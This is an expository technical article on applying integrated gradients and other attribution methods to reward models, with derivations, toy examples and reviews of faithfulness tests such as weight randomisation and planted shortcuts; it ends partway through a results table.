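# Integrated gradients and other attribution methods applied to reward models, and how faithful they are

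## What a reward model computes and what it means to explain a score

A reward model, sometimes called a "preference model", is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a prediction of how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models in RLHF, a training technique that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements on pairs of responses and fit a reward model to those judgements. Last, they adjust the language model, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning, so that its responses score higher.

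An attribution method divides a single score among parts, such as the words of the response or the layers of the network. Integrated gradients, for example, averages gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. A method like this returns a list of numbers for any input, but only an experiment can show whether those numbers predict what happens when someone edits the response or interferes with the network.

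### Architecture and training

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that move information between positions. The vector at one position after a given layer is a hidden state. In an ordinary language model, a final matrix converts the last hidden state into one number for every token in the vocabulary. To build a reward model, developers take such a network after pretraining, throw that matrix away and put a linear layer with a single output in its place. For a prompt x and a response y the score is

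r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

where h is the final hidden state at the last token, w is a weight vector of the same length and b is a constant. The vector w is the reward direction: the score measures how far h points along it. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an open reward model that Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examines, h has 4,096 entries and comes out of 32 layers. The recipe works at larger sizes too. The developers behind *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a chat model with 72 billion parameters, added a linear predictor on top of its last hidden layer, and trained for one pass over their preference data.

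*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) explains that the standard loss applies only to the output at the final token, and that training and inference both discard the outputs at all other tokens. A researcher could apply w to the hidden state at every earlier token and plot a running score, but standard training gives those intermediate scores no target. (Process reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning, do get a label for each step.) An ordinary reward model therefore gives one score for the whole response, and assigning credit to individual words requires another method.

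The training data are preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a mark on the one that a person, or sometimes another language model, preferred. Write y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = exp r(x, y⁺) / [exp r(x, y⁺) + exp r(x, y⁻)]

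Dividing top and bottom by exp r(x, y⁺) gives σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over all the pairs:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. With equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and the gradient raises its score relative to the rejected one's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

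### The arbitrary offset

Because the loss contains only a difference between two responses to the same prompt, it cannot pin down the score itself. Take any function g of the prompt and define a new score r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + g(x). Then

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) + g(x) − r(x, y⁻) − g(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

and every preference probability stays where it was. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) treats two such reward functions as equivalent and calls the ambiguity a well-known under-specification of this family of models. The paper also proves that both lead to the same optimal policy. That makes sense, since g(x) adds the same amount to every response the policy could give to x. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) draws the practical moral that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning from one prompt to the next. Differences within a prompt do have a meaning: a gap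 of 1 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1.

Because g(x) does not depend on the response, its derivative with respect to any response token is zero, and removing a response token leaves it unchanged. Any method based on derivatives of the score, or on differences in it, therefore gives response tokens the same attributions under r and r′. The attributions of prompt tokens, however, include whatever g contributes, and g can be any function of the prompt.

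Suppose a user asks whether an essay is good, and an attribution method assigns 2.5 points to the words of the response and 0.5 to the words of the prompt. A second reward model is identical except that it adds 10 points whenever the prompt contains the word "essay". The two models rank every preference pair the same way and have the same loss. The response words still receive 2.5 points, but the prompt words now receive 10.5, so the prompt's share of the total rises from a sixth to about four fifths. Percentages are therefore unsafe even for response tokens, because the total they are divided by includes the offset.

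The prompt still matters to a preference, because a good answer to one question can be a bad answer to another. Attributing the difference r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) instead of a single score avoids the problem by removing the prompt-only term g before the method starts. Similarly, a layer that adds an equal amount along the reward direction for every response to a prompt raises the score without changing which response is preferred.

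### Why explain a single score

The policy will be trained to score well, so it will tend to produce whatever the reward model rewards. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and lists over-optimisation of the proxy and a bias towards length among the known problems of RLHF. Developers want to know whether a reward model rewards length, flattery or bullet points before they train a policy with it.

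A reward model can fit its data well and still rank answers wrongly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters who systematically favour familiar formats or concise answers regardless of content. Bradley-Terry scores can represent this bias perfectly, so the reward model learns it and misranks a pair whenever the bias outweighs the difference the raters would have cared about on reflection. Held-out pairs from the same raters contain the same bias, so accuracy on them probably won't reveal the problem.

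Some direct evidence suggests that open reward models score text in ways their developers did not intend. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten of these models to score every possible one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were roughly 128,000 answers for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. Scores differed substantially between models with similar training. The models overvalued frequent tokens and gave systematically low scores to references to certain identity groups, possibly as a side effect of training for harmlessness. Exhaustive search is impractical for responses longer than a token or so.

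For longer text, a researcher can write pairs of responses that differ in one trait and compare the scores. Nadaf did this for two open models and found that Skywork's penalised extra formatting while ArmoRM rewarded it. Only two pairs tested that trait, so the result is weak evidence at most. This method also finds only the biases someone thought to test for. Attribution is attractive because it starts from an actual response with a suspiciously high score and might point to a cause nobody had considered.

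An attribution can divide the score among input tokens, model components or internal features. Input tokens are the most direct choice, because a reader can see, for example, that the phrase "Great question!" received 0.8 points and can delete it. Model components are the attention layers, which move information between positions, and the feed-forward layers (MLPs), which transform it at each position. Attributing the score to them shows where in the network the computation happens, but not what it is about. Internal features are directions in a hidden state that researchers hope correspond to ideas. A feature for flattery, if there is one, should respond to flattery in any wording.

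### Ablation, activation patching and sparse autoencoders

Ablation means removing a part and measuring how much the score changes. The experimenter deletes a token or replaces it with a padding token, and usually sets the output of a component or feature to zero. Because the result is a measured effect, ablation is often used to check other methods. One weakness is that zero is not a neutral value for most activations, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zeroing typically puts the network in a state that did not occur in training. Substituting the average activation over a dataset is a little better. Another weakness is that later parts of a network sometimes compensate for the missing one, so an important component can look fairly minor under ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite a figure of about 70% for how much of the lost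 effect this compensation restored in language models.

Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from a different input. With a reward model, the experimenter runs the network on one response and saves its activations, then runs it on a second response while overwriting one component's activation with the saved version, and records the change in the score. The two responses can come from a preference pair. Copying an activation from the rejected response into the run on the chosen one, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, tests whether the original activation was necessary for the high score. Denoising copies in the other direction and tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the high score. The two tests can disagree. If the score needs both component A and component B, noising either one lowers it, but denoising either one alone does nothing. If either component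 is enough, noising one alone does nothing, but denoising one restores the score. Patching also detects only what differs between the two inputs, so if both responses open with the same compliment, it can't detect a reward for compliments. A full sweep takes one run per component, so researchers often estimate the results from gradients instead, which is called attribution patching.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller-purpose network that researchers train on hidden states saved from the first. It rewrites each hidden state as

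h ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ + b

Here each dᵢ is a fixed direction that the SAE has learned, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active on the present input, and b is a constant vector (unrelated to the scalar b in the reward head). Training forces nearly all the fᵢ to zero for any given input, so only a few features are active. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. These names can be persuasive, but they describe the SAE's approximation of the hidden state, which omits an error term that may itself affect the score. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen at random values. On a test that predicts concepts from five features at a time, the frozen versions did only 3 to 8% worse. So even when people can interpret a feature, it takes an ablation to show that the network computes with it.

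### Faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing people find it. In one of its examples, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these highlights than without them, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. A faithful explanation can also be unconvincing. If a reward model gives longer responses higher scores because of their length, a faithful attribution will spread credit over filler words and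 look like noise, and a reader may well prefer an unfaithful one that highlights "accurate" and "helpful".

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model will fail on some input. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers measure faithfulness with proxy tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

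*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a more usable definition of faithfulness. The definition is relative to a particular model, a family of interventions (such as masking a token or changing a feature) and a tolerance ξ, and it sets two conditions. It was written for language models, but it also applies to reward models if the reward score replaces the output used in the paper.

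The agreement condition requires attributions to predict the effects of interventions. Let Δr be the measured change in the score and Δ̂r the change the attribution implies. Agreement means |Δr − Δ̂r| ≤ ξ for every intervention in the family, where ξ is the tolerance. If "Great question!" has an attribution of 0.8 and masking it lowers the score by 0.2, the error is 0.6, and the attribution fails at any tolerance below that. Removing several phrases at once is a harder test. The natural prediction is the sum of their attributions, which will be wrong if two compliments are redundant and the model rewards only the first.

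The other condition, validity, requires that the test use only interventions the model was trained to handle. A reward model trained only on complete responses may react to a response full of padding tokens in ways that have little to do with how it scores normal text. If an attribution disagrees with such an experiment, the attribution might be wrong, or the experiment might be measuring the model's reaction to unfamiliar input, and the number alone is not enough to tell which. Madsen and colleagues use these two conditions to criticize most existing methods. In their view, gradients fail on agreement because they measure the effect of an infinitesimal change, while people care about the effect of removing whole words, and perturbation methods fail on validity.

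They have an interest here, since the paper presents a language model they built to meet the conditions. Their definition of validity is also strict. Read literally, it rules out nearly every deletion test on an ordinary reward model, because hardly anyone trains reward models on responses with parts deleted. It seems more sensible to treat validity as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness. Patching is more valid than zeroing, since each activation it inserts occurred on a real input, even if the combination never did. Replacing the response with another fluent one stays closest to the training data, but it usually changes several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them changed the score.

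## Integrated gradients worked out on one scored response

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which can be very different from the effect of deleting a word. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that uses only the gradient there gives x no credit, even though f would be 0 if x were 0. Integrated gradients (IG), the paper's solution, averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

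### From one gradient to an average of many

Tokens are discrete, so nobody can change one by a tiny amount. Gradient methods work instead on the embeddings, the vectors that the network looks up for each token before its first layer. Write eₜ for the embedding of token t, E for the full list of embeddings, and r(E) for the reward score. The cheapest attribution is gradient times input:

gₜ = eₜ · ∇ₜ r(E)

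where ∇ₜ r is the gradient of the score with respect to eₜ and the dot is a dot product. One forward pass and one backward pass give gₜ for every token at once. The method is still in use: *Grad2Reward* (2026) applies it to a judge model's verdict in order to divide a reward among the tokens of a response.

IG also needs a baseline E′, which supplies a reference embedding e′ₜ at each position. For entry j of token t the attribution is

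IGₜⱼ = (eₜⱼ − e′ₜⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂r/∂eₜⱼ (E′ + α(E − E′)) dα

At α = 0 the network receives the baseline and at α = 1 the actual text. In between, all the tokens move together along a straight line. In practice a sum over m points replaces the integral:

IGₜⱼ ≈ (eₜⱼ − e′ₜⱼ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂r/∂eₜⱼ (E′ + (k/m)(E − E′)), for k = 1, …, m

Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this formula is gradient times input when it uses a single step and a baseline of zeros. It also works on a network's internal features, with their activations in place of the embeddings.

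The result is one number for every entry of every embedding. In an 8-billion-parameter model with 4,096 entries per embedding, a response of 300 tokens gets about 1.2 million of them. Adding up the entries gives one attribution per token:

aₜ = Σⱼ IGₜⱼ

*GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), a method for steering language models, ranks tokens by this signed sum. Because the sum is a dot product averaged along the path, it has the advantage of staying the same if the embedding space is rotated, while the separate entries would change. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) instead discards the sign by taking absolute values before grouping tokens into segments, because a wrong turn in a chain of reasoning can have a negative attribution and still help the model reach the answer. This seems like a bad choice for a reward model, since a developer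 first wants to know whether a phrase raised or lowered the score.

### The axioms, and why the attributions add up

Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test input. They therefore started from properties that any attribution method ought to have:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to r(E) − r(E′).
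- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one variable and have different scores, that variable gets a nonzero attribution. (This follows from completeness.)
- Dummy: a variable that never affects the function gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however different their weights.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions. If a developer averages two reward models, the attributions average too.
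- Symmetry: if swapping two variables never changes the function, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

Gradient times input fails on sensitivity, as the flat function above shows, and therefore on completeness. IG satisfies all six.

The proof of completeness takes three lines. Let φ(α) = r(E′ + α(E − E′)) be the score at a point on the path, so that φ(0) = r(E′) and φ(1) = r(E). By the chain rule,

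φ′(α) = Σₜ Σⱼ (eₜⱼ − e′ₜⱼ) × ∂r/∂eₜⱼ (E′ + α(E − E′))

Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes φ(1) − φ(0), and each term on the right becomes IGₜⱼ, so

r(E) − r(E′) = Σₜ Σⱼ IGₜⱼ = Σₜ aₜ

The gradient has to exist along nearly all of the path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂), which has no gradient anywhere on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) because x₁ = x₂ at every point. A path is unlikely to run along a kink like this when the input has thousands of dimensions.

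The proof works for any smooth path between the same endpoints, so every such path gives the same total, but different paths can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the axioms single out the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn cite counterexamples to both steps of that argument and prove corrected versions, which need extra axioms, such as one about rescaling an input. The straight line is therefore justified if you accept the extra axioms, but none of the axioms, old or new, covers how removing a token changes the score.

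### The procedure for a reward model

Suppose a user asks whether an essay is good and a reward model gives the reply a score of 2.5. (The numbers here are invented.) To attribute that score, a researcher would go through these steps:

1. Choose a baseline and score it. A common choice keeps the prompt and puts the embedding of the padding token at every position of the response. The markers that open and close the response should stay, because the model computes the score from the hidden state at the last token. The attention mask should also stay as it was for the real text, or the network will skip the padding altogether. Say the baseline scores −1.0. The attributions then have to add up to 3.5.
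2. Make m blends of baseline and response. In blend k, each response embedding has moved a fraction k/m of the way from padding to the actual word.
3. Run each blend through the model and backpropagate from the score to the embeddings. The weights stay frozen.
4. Average the gradients over the m blends, multiply by the difference between actual and baseline embeddings, and add up the entries for each token.
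5. Compare the total with 3.5. If 20 steps give 3.9, the completeness error is 0.4 and m is too small. If 100 steps give 3.55, the error is 0.05, which is probably good enough.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the right value. For a translation model they used 100 to 1,000, because that network was highly nonlinear. Later work often uses fewer steps. Nguyen and colleagues use 5 to 20 on language models, and *Is Reasoning Always Useful?* (2026) uses 16 on a model that scores how well a query matches a document or image. None of these networks is a reward model, so checking the total is safer than copying one of these step counts.

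The completeness check tests only the numerical integration. Errors on different tokens can cancel in the total, so it's worth checking that the individual attributions have also converged. A small completeness error also doesn't show that the path makes sense. The point halfway between the embeddings of the padding token and "great" is not the embedding of any word, and the model was never trained on it, but completeness still holds.

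### Two rewards worked by hand

Take a response of two tokens whose embeddings are single numbers, u = v = 1, with a baseline of u = v = 0. Suppose u and v are two compliments and the model gives a full point for either one. This is the redundant reward:

r = 1 − max(0, 1 − u − v)

Now suppose instead that u is a number and v is its unit, and that each is worthless without the other. This is the joint reward:

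r = u·v

Both rewards are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual response.

With the redundant reward, 1 − u − v equals −1 at the actual response, so the maximum is 0 and the score is flat there. Both gradients are therefore zero, and gradient times input gives each compliment 0. Removing one compliment gives r(0, 1) = 1 − max(0, 0) = 1, so the score doesn't change. IG follows the path u = v = α, along which the score is 1 − max(0, 1 − 2α). The derivative with respect to u is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 afterwards, so its integral is 0.5. IG therefore gives u 0.5 and, by symmetry, v 0.5.

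With the joint reward, the derivative with respect to u is v, which is 1 at the actual response. Gradient times input therefore assigns 1 to each token, a total of 2, although the score rose by only 1. Removing either token lowers the score by 1, to 0. Along the path, the derivative with respect to u is α, and the integral of α from 0 to 1 is 0.5. Sarpong and Commey work the same example and get the same answer.

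| | Redundant reward | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Score lost by removing one token | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Score lost by removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

IG assigns 0.5 to each token in both cases, even though the two rewards have opposite structures. Deleting one compliment leaves the reward unchanged, while deleting the unit removes the whole gain of 1. By the agreement condition of Madsen and colleagues, IG is therefore off by 0.5 on each single-token removal, though it predicts the effect of removing both tokens exactly. More steps or a better path can't fix this, because each reward treats its two tokens alike and rises by 1, so any method that satisfies symmetry and completeness has to assign 0.5 to each.

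Gradient times input matches the single removals in both examples, but it doesn't in general. For the function f at the start, with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, gradient times input gives 0, while removing x lowers the output by 1 and IG gives 1. When only one token differs from the baseline, completeness guarantees that IG equals the effect of removing it, but the two can differ when several tokens change at once.

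IG can also give zero to a token that the score depends on. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zeros. Along the path, x₁ is always the smaller value, so it gets the whole point and x₂ gets nothing. They compare this with the Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be added and gives each input half a point, and they think it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer. Neither answer matches the effect of deleting x₂, since setting it to 0 lowers the minimum by the full point, from 1 to 0.

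Some researchers would give up completeness instead. In the comments on Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post that argues for IG, one reader doubts that anyone needs the property, and another replies that numbers without some bound on their total hardly count as attributions. The two toy rewards support the first reader's view, at least if the aim is to predict the effects of edits. The true effects of single removals add up to 0 in one case and 2 in the other, so a method that forces them to add up to 1 misstates them. Completeness is essential if the aim is to divide a total, as in splitting a bill.

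Four scores are enough to tell the structures apart, because r(1, 1) − r(1, 0) − r(0, 1) + r(0, 0) is −1 for the redundant reward and +1 for the joint one. But a response of 300 tokens has 44,850 pairs, which is too many to test this way on a large model. Sarpong and Commey describe an extension called integrated Hessians, which integrates second derivatives to attribute the score to pairs of inputs.

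The toy rewards also show how the completeness error shrinks as steps are added. The right total is 1 throughout.

| Steps | Redundant reward: each token (total) | Joint reward: each token (total) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (0) | 1 (2) |
| 5 | 0.4 (0.8) | 0.6 (1.2) |
| 20 | 0.45 (0.9) | 0.525 (1.05) |
| 100 | 0.49 (0.98) | 0.505 (1.01) |

The error comes from evaluating the gradient at the far end of each step. With 20 steps and gradients evaluated at the midpoints, both totals are exactly 1. The totals won't be exact for a real reward model, but using midpoints takes no extra computation and usually reduces the error.

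### Attributing a preference

IG can also be applied to a preference pair instead of a single score. Keep the prompt x fixed, and let b⁺ and b⁻ be the baselines for the chosen response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻. Completeness gives

Σ a⁺ = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, b⁺)

Σ a⁻ = r(x, y⁻) − r(x, b⁻)

where each sum runs over the tokens of one response. Subtracting and rearranging,

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = (Σ a⁺ − Σ a⁻) + (r(x, b⁺) − r(x, b⁻))

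If the responses have the same length and the baseline is all padding, b⁺ and b⁻ are the same input and the last bracket is zero. Otherwise one baseline has more padding than the other, and the model may well score them differently. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and scores 3.0, the rejected one has 50 tokens and scores 1.0, and baselines of 200 and 50 padding tokens score −0.5 and −1.5. The attributions add up to 3.5 for the chosen response and 2.5 for the rejected one, a difference of 1.0. The preference is 2.0 points, so half of it is not attributed to any word in either response.

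That missing half could be what the developer was looking for. Suppose a reward model gives 0.01 points per token, whatever the tokens are. Changing an embedding never changes its score, so every gradient is zero and IG attributes zero to every token. The model's entire preference for the longer response comes from the difference between the baselines' scores. IG with a baseline of the same length as the response can therefore miss a bias that depends only on length. IG results on preference pairs should include the baseline difference alongside the token attributions.

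Padding the shorter response until the lengths match removes the baseline term, but the model then scores an artificial text instead of the original response. If the two responses already have the same length and differ in only a few words, it is neater to use the rejected response as the baseline for the chosen one. The attributions then add up to exactly r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻), and every position where the two responses agree gets zero. Most preference pairs don't line up token by token, so this option is usually unavailable.

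Nguyen and colleagues avoid the problem by attributing the difference between two outputs to the input tokens, which both outputs share. They apply IG to the log-probability that a language model gives the preferred output minus the log-probability it gives the dispreferred one. The equivalent for a reward model would attribute r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) to the words of the prompt. That could show which part of a question made one answer score higher than the other, but it can't pick out phrases in the answers.

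### Choosing the baseline

Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a page of course notes on attribution, lists five baselines for language models: zero embeddings, padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text. All five have problems on a reward model.

- Padding is at least a real token. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, argue that it almost never occurs inside a response and so carries little content there, and in their training experiments on process reward models it worked better than the alternatives they tried. But they use it to stand in for one token at a time. IG starts from a whole response made of padding, which is a much stranger input.
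- Zero embeddings were the original recommendation for text. Sundararajan and colleagues reasoned that training leaves unimportant words with small embeddings, so that zero is the limit of unimportance, though they acknowledged that an all-zero input is not valid text. Their example was a small question classifier, and the argument may not carry over to a large pretrained model.
- The mean embedding of the vocabulary has a more typical scale, but it doesn't correspond to any token either.
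- A mask token works well if the model learned during training what it stands for. Madsen and colleagues use one because their model's training consists of filling in masked tokens. Most reward models start from chat models that predict the next token, and those never learned to treat any embedding as missing information. Madsen and colleagues count both zero and padding embeddings as unfamiliar input for such models.
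- Random text, or another response to the same prompt, keeps the starting point realistic. A single example is arbitrary, so Sarpong and Commey describe a variant that averages over many baselines drawn from the data. The attributions then divide the gap between this response's score and the average baseline score.

Sundararajan and colleagues also advise choosing a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the attributions add up to approximately the output itself. This makes sense for a classifier, where zero means no probability. But a reward score has an arbitrary offset, so a baseline that scores zero isn't special, and the attributions can only explain the difference between the response's score and the baseline's. Even Apollo Research, whose post recommends IG, admits it has no principled way to choose a baseline.

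We also have to choose whether to interpolate the prompt. *Is Reasoning Always Useful?* holds it fixed and interpolates only the generated tokens. This seems the better default for reward models because it keeps the arbitrary offset out of the attributions. If the prompt is interpolated too, both the prompt and the response are partly erased along most of the path.

The choice of baseline also changes how much credit the response gets. Suppose that in the joint reward, u is a word of the prompt and v is a word of the response. Moving both from the baseline gives each a credit of 0.5. Holding the prompt fixed means starting from (1, 0), and Sarpong and Commey show that v then gets the full credit of 1. Both results are correct for the comparison they make, so an IG score is close to meaningless unless its baseline is reported.

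### What it costs

IG with m steps takes m forward passes and m backward passes, plus one forward pass to score the baseline. A preference pair doubles that. Gradient times input takes one forward pass and one backward pass. Removing tokens one at a time takes one forward pass per token, plus one for the intact response, and no backward passes.

A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as one or two forward passes, so 50 steps of IG, each with one forward and one backward pass, take about as much as 100 to 150 forward passes. For a response of 300 tokens, removing every token one at a time takes two or three times as much compute as IG. For a response of 40 tokens, IG takes two or three times as much as removal, and removal has the advantage of measuring a real effect. Researchers who only need to know about whole phrases can remove those instead, which takes about ten forward passes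 for a response with ten phrases.

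## How gradient attributions have failed faithfulness tests

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained neural networks to predict the reward in simple video games and used gradients to find which pixels the predictions depended on. As far as they knew, nobody had applied such methods to a reward function before. They wanted a way to check a reward before training an agent on it. When an agent trained on a learned reward behaves badly, watching it doesn't show whether the fault lies in the reward or in the training.

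### Learned rewards in video games

The training task was easy. The networks learned from the game's true reward on an expert player's moves rather than from human preferences, so noisy labels can't explain any flaws.

The first game was a grid of 11 × 11 pixels in which an agent earns 1 point for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. The goal is placed at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The network receives two images, one from before a move and one from after it. The game computes the reward from both, by locating the goal in the first image and checking whether the agent covers it in the second. But the network's gradients were far larger for the second image than for the first. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if it could detect a goal in the second image and 1 if it couldn't. The gradients suggested this hypothesis, but it took images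 edited by hand to confirm it. With no goal on the board, the network gave nearly 1. With two goals, one of them covered by the agent, it gave nearly 0, and with many goals it gave a negative number.

The same network then served as the reward in a version of the game with two goals. Its outputs were badly wrong, at about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. But agents trained on it did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one.

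Michaud and colleagues made saliency maps for two Atari games by blurring one region of the screen at a time and recording how much the predicted reward changed. The ball mattered most in Breakout. In Seaquest it was the score display, which reveals the reward because it updates when a point is scored. When they removed the display, the Seaquest predictions became noisy, as expected from the map. But agents trained on the noisy reward earned 540 points, or 58% of the 934 earned by agents trained on the true reward without the display. With the display in place, agents trained on the predicted reward earned 712 points, or 41% of the 1,746 earned with the true reward. The map correctly identified the network's main cue but was a poor guide to how losing that cue would affect training.

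Michaud and colleagues say this happens because the methods treat every change in output as equally important. Multiplying all rewards by a large constant changes every attribution but no behaviour, while swapping the scores of the best and second-best options may barely change the rewards but change behaviour a lot. A scalar output makes the problem worse because a reward score, unlike a classifier's output, has no threshold at which a decision flips. With a language reward model, it therefore makes sense to check whether removing a phrase changes which response scores higher, as well as how much it lowers the score.

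Michaud and colleagues tried integrated gradients, Shapley values and two other methods, and found that all performed poorly in the games they tested, though they give no figures. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had already concluded from tests on Atari agents that saliency maps are better for exploring an agent's behavior than for explaining it. Later work on learned rewards has relied more on edited inputs. One example is *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024), which names the study by Michaud and colleagues as its closest predecessor.

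### Randomising the weights

The other main tests used image or text classifiers, so their implications for a language reward model are inferred from how the methods work.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether attributions change when random numbers replace a model's learned weights, as they should if they explain what the model has learned. They randomised Inception v3, an image classifier, in 17 stages from the output layer down to the input, and computed attributions at each stage. They did the same with smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothes. Plain gradients changed substantially, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave nearly the same picture however much of the network they had randomised.

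IG and gradient times input fell in between. Their maps of a bird photograph still showed a recognisable outline of the bird after several stages of randomisation. The ranking of pixels by absolute attribution also stayed similar to the original. But when the signs were kept, the rank correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Integrated gradients (IG) multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between input and baseline, so the size of an attribution partly reflects the input itself. For the linear score r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with input (10, 0.1) and a baseline of zeros, IG gives attributions of 10w₁ and 0.1w₂. If each weight is randomly set to +1 or −1, the absolute attributions are always 10 and 0.1, and only their signs depend on the weights.

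In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The networks' IG maps differed mainly in sign from those of networks trained on the correct labels, and the digit's shape was still clear enough that an analyst might well have accepted the maps as explanations.

This failure also occurs with a scalar reward, since tokens whose embeddings lie far from the padding embedding will tend to get large attributions of either sign, whatever the model has learned. Only the signs of the attributions distinguish a reward model from its opposite. Replacing the reward direction w with −w reverses every preference. By linearity, each IG attribution then changes sign but keeps its size, so a ranking by absolute value is identical for the two models. This is a strong reason to keep the signs, which *Segment-Level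 Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* discards for reasoning steps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticised randomisation tests because their results depend on the data. If an image contains only one object, attributions for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. The paper's experiments instead used images with several objects and separate models trained to respond to different ones. Guided backpropagation now passed, as plain gradients did, so the test no longer gave a reason to prefer either. A language version might train one reward model to favour short answers and another to favour polite ones, then compare their attributions on the same responses. Passing a randomisation test shows only that an attribution depends on the weights, not that it predicts the effect of editing the input.

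### Planting a cue in the training data

Usually nobody knows which words a model relies on. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, addressed this by choosing the words themselves. They took three text classification datasets (short film reviews, long film reviews and toxic comments) and added synthetic examples amounting to 20% of the original data. They made each synthetic example by inserting new tokens into a real text, and those tokens alone determined the label.

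The planted cues were of three kinds: a single token, a token that counted only if another special token was also present, and a pair of tokens whose order gave the label. On test sets where only the cue predicted the label, models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The models trained on the mixed data must therefore have used the cue, so a faithful attribution should rank it first.

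The measure is precision, which is the share of the k top-ranked tokens that belong to the cue, where k is the number of tokens in the cue. Bastings and colleagues tested BERT, a transformer from 2018, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word. Each average below covers nine combinations of dataset and cue.

| Method | BERT: average (range) | LSTM: average |
|---|---|---|
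| Length of the gradient vector | 0.98 (0.87–1.00) | 0.61 |
| LIME with 3,000 masked copies | 0.83 (0.59–1.00) | 0.85 |
| IG, mask baseline (unknown-word token for the LSTM) | 0.65 (0.47–0.99) | 0.84 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.44 (0.29–0.59) | 0.88 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 (0.29–0.59) | 0.82 |
| IG, padding baseline | 0.36 (0.14–0.79) | 0.82 |

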